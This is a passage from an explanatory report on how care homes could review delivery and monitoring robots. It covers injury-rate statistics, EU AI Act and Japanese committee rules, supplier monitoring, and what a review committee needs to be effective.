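If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. This is the highest rate consistent with *T* hours without an injury at 95 percent confidence, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

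After 1,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. A robot that works ten hours a day takes 100 days to reach 1,000 hours, so after more than three months without an injury, a home cannot rule out that its robot will injure someone about once a month.

To rule out a rate above 1 injury per 10,000 hours, the robot would need about 30,000 hours without an injury. One robot working ten hours a day would take more than eight years, but thirty robots would take 100 days. If one person were injured during that time, the total would rise to about 47,000 hours, or 158 days for thirty robots. Even this standard is not very strict, since 300 robots working the same hours would injure about 110 people a year at that rate.

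The robots in the MoveCare trial hit nobody, but they were active for only about 440 hours. By the same calculation, their true rate could still be nearly 7 collisions per 1,000 hours of activity.

Real data support weaker conclusions than the formula gives. If staff report only half of all injuries, thirty robots need 60,000 hours without a reported injury, instead of 30,000, to support the same conclusion. A software update can also change how the robot avoids people, so hours logged before the update may be poor evidence of how it behaves afterwards. With an update every month, thirty robots collect only 9,000 hours on each version, enough to rule out an injury rate above 1 in 3,000 hours. Results from quiet homes with wide corridors also may not apply to crowded homes.

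No single home can show that its robot is safe by waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt. It needs data from many homes that all count injuries in the same way. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem, since sites differ in their workflows, staffing and privacy rules.

Collision rates are hard to compare partly because robots differ in how far they drive per hour. Hawes and colleagues compare their STRANDS robots with the CoBots, four robots that another project ran for three years. The CoBots covered 1,006 kilometres in about 1,280 hours, while the STRANDS robots covered 116 kilometres in about 2,500 hours, including time on the charger. The CoBots therefore drove about 17 times as far per hour on average. Two robots with the same collision rate per kilometre could have very different rates per hour, so homes should report both distance and hours in motion.

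### Who could carry out the review

Several bodies could review a care robot, but they differ in what they can see and whether they can stop it.

| Body | Members | Data | Frequency | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Researchers, clinicians, lay people | What the research team submits | Before the study, then as its rules require | Can end the study, but not later use |
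| Quality committee in a US nursing home | Director of nursing, medical director, infection specialist and at least three other staff, including a leader | The home's own records | At least quarterly | Depends on management |
| Japanese technology committee | Managers, care staff and other professions | Device data, near misses, staff surveys | At least every three months | None specified |
| Outside ethics board | The home chooses | What the home agrees to share | The home decides | Advisory, unless the home agrees otherwise |
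| Supplier's monitoring team | Supplier's staff | Data from all its robots and reports from homes | Continuous | Can halt its own robots |
| Care inspector | Public officials | Records the inspector requests | Often a year or more apart | Can restrict or close the home |

A research ethics committee has experience protecting people who cannot consent, but its role normally ends with the study. If the home then buys the robot, the committee has no say in how the home uses it. Its attention may be limited even during a study, because most new federally funded studies in the United States that pose minimal risk have not needed a yearly review since 2019.

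EU law creates an odd contrast between trials and daily use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and any ethics review that other laws require still applies. The supplier and the home must both have qualified people with the training and authority to oversee the test. A country that allows such tests for AI in machinery must apply the same conditions.

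A home that tests a delivery robot with high-risk AI under these rules will therefore need a competent overseer. Once the robot enters daily use, no AI rule will require one, because Article 26 no longer applies to machinery. The trial will not have shown that the robot is safe either. One robot working ten hours a day for six months operates for about 1,800 hours, which can rule out only a rate of harmful events above 1 in 600 hours.

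An outside ethics board could continue after the trial. Its members might include a resident's relative, a nurse from another home and someone who understands robots. No general law requires a care home to have such a board. The home would have to agree in writing to show the board its incident records and follow its decisions. Otherwise, the board could only give advice.

### Japan's committees

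Japan has made regular review a condition of extra payments for care technology. Under a March 2024 health ministry notice, a home that claims the payment must have a committee that considers residents' safety, the quality of care and the burden on staff. The committee must include people who provide care. It must meet at least every three months and may do so by video.

Its tasks cover much of what a robot review would need. Members use data from the monitoring devices to check whether residents' condition has worsened. They consider keeping regular rounds for residents at particular risk, analyse accidents and near misses involving the devices, and work out how to prevent more. They also ask staff about stress, overtime and breaks. The home must check the devices for faults as part of daily work and have them inspected regularly with the maker's help. Any time the technology saves should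 go first to improving care and reducing staff workload.

The ministry's slides list two levels of payment, 10 and 100 units a month for each resident. At about 10 yen a unit, a home with 60 residents would receive roughly 6,000 or 60,000 yen a month. The ministry is also making such committees compulsory for residential care in general, after a three-year transition that began with the 2024 payment reform.

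The notice covers bed sensors, staff headsets and record-keeping software, so a home with only a delivery robot would not qualify for the payment. Residents or their families can have a monitoring device switched off, but the notice does not give them a seat on the committee. The notice also does not let the committee suspend a device when managers disagree.

Another gap in the reporting rules is that the yearly data homes send the ministry do not include the number of accidents, near misses or false alarms. Homes report residents' wellbeing, working hours, overtime and leave, and those on the upper payment add staff stress and how staff spend their time. Each home also submits a summary of the committee's minutes. Without the counts, thousands of homes could discuss their near misses carefully and still not produce the pooled figures needed to study rare injuries.

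### What the supplier has to monitor

The supplier is in the best position to pool data, and the AI Act will require it to do so for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, the supplier must have a post-market monitoring system, based on a written plan, to collect and analyse data on each AI system's performance throughout its life. The supplier uses this data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. The data can come from homes or other sources.

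The Commission was due to set a detailed template for these plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers explain in the text published by the Council of the EU that suppliers should have more freedom to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. That makes sense for a small company, but homes and authorities cannot compare robots if each supplier defines a near miss differently.

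These duties are due to apply to most mobile robots only through the Machinery Regulation, by August 2028. Until then, a care home that wants the supplier to monitor its delivery robot has to write that into the contract.

Even with a monitoring plan, the supplier decides what counts as a pattern, and halting every robot of one model would cost it money. For systems that stay under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can demand the supplier's documentation and data sets. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. An authority that has a reason to investigate can use these powers to check the supplier's conclusions.

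Care inspectors have the strongest powers over the home but may not visit for a year or more. An inspector who asks for the review body's last four sets of minutes and the incident log for the same period could tell within an hour whether the home ever acted on what the body found.

### Evidence that review changes practice

There is little direct evidence from care robots. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that few studies report benefits from large, long deployments at many sites, and that many measure engagement rather than outcomes such as safety.

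In STRANDS, an encouraging example, Hawes and colleagues traced most of the 2014 failures to crashes and deadlocks in their own software, changed how they built it, and had much longer runs the following year. However, they could rewrite the software themselves, which a care home's committee cannot do. The comparison between the two years is also imperfect, because the Vienna robot had different work in the second year and completed 865 tasks, compared with 1,985 in the first.

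The experience of the two Chinese nursing homes also suggests that regular discussion can change practice. Both homes turned staff workarounds into shared alert settings, though they too had engineers on hand to respond.

Japan's system could produce better evidence, but its design makes this difficult. To receive the upper payment, a home normally has to show that, after at least three months with the technology, residents' wellbeing and cognitive scores have not fallen and staff are working fewer hours and taking at least as much leave as before. But every home that claims the payment has both the technology and a committee, so the results cannot separate the committee's effect from the technology's. Homes with poor results do not qualify for the upper payment, which makes those that do look better than average.

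The resident survey is also small, covering about five people, and homes may prioritize those who can answer for themselves. If a sensor distresses one resident in 60, a random sample of five has only an 8 percent chance of including her. The chance is probably lower if she has advanced dementia.

Healthcare offers stronger evidence on a related practice, measuring how professionals work and reporting the results back to them. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 140 trials of this practice. In the typical comparison, the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice rose by 4.3 percentage points. The gain was half a point or less in a quarter of the comparisons and 16 points or more in another quarter. Feedback tended to work better when performance was initially poor, when a supervisor or colleague gave it more than once, and when it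 included clear targets and a plan of action.

These trials were mostly about doctors and nurses changing their own habits, such as what they prescribe. A carer who learns that the robot gave 60 false alarms last week can't reduce them by trying harder. The results are therefore most relevant to what the home controls, such as whether staff report near misses or keep doing night rounds. Even there, any improvement is likely to be modest, and there may be none.

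Hospitals have more experience of reviewing AI than care homes do, but many do not check the tools they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had tested for bias. These figures do not show whether the hospitals changed anything as a result. Care homes have fewer specialists than hospitals, so they will probably find such checks harder.

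A chain of care homes could produce better evidence itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend planned reviews with caregivers every few weeks, and a record of which settings changed and how safety events and false alarms changed afterwards. A chain with twenty homes could start the reviews in ten, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. If false alarms and recovery times improved only in the first ten during those six months, the reviews would be the likely reason. Near misses would be harder to interpret, because a good review may lead staff to report more of them.

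### What a working review needs

A review can fail even when everyone attends and the data are accurate. Suppose the near-miss count reaches five and the committee recommends taking the robot off the evening round, but the manager has already cut the staff who used to carry the drinks. If the committee can only recommend, the robot will stay on the round. The committee needs the power to suspend the robot, or the manager should at least have to give written reasons for overruling it.

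The fixed threshold also guards against bias among the committee's own members. A deputy manager who chose the robot may believe that this month's five near misses were all bad luck, but the threshold requires action whatever she believes, so she only has to decide how to act.

At least one reviewer should have no stake in the robot's success. This could be a nurse from another home or a member of a local residents' organisation. That person needs individual incident reports as well as monthly totals, because an average recovery time of four minutes may hide one evening when the robot blocked a bathroom door for an hour with a resident inside. Removing names, and including images only when an incident requires them, lets an outsider read these reports without learning much about residents' private lives.

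Residents can tell the committee things that no measure records, for example that the robot frightens them or that they miss the carer who used to bring the tea. A resident or relative should sit on the committee, and a carer can pass on the views of people who can't attend. One representative can't speak for everyone, so the committee should also read the record of mutes, refusals and complaints.

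The committee should publish its results, including hours of operation, distance travelled, injuries, near misses and any suspensions. Publication puts pressure on managers to act and lets families compare homes, though a home that reports honestly may look worse than one that hides its incidents. If homes used the same definitions, the comparison would be fairer and they could pool their data without depending on the supplier. An inspector could also check the published figures against the robot's logs.
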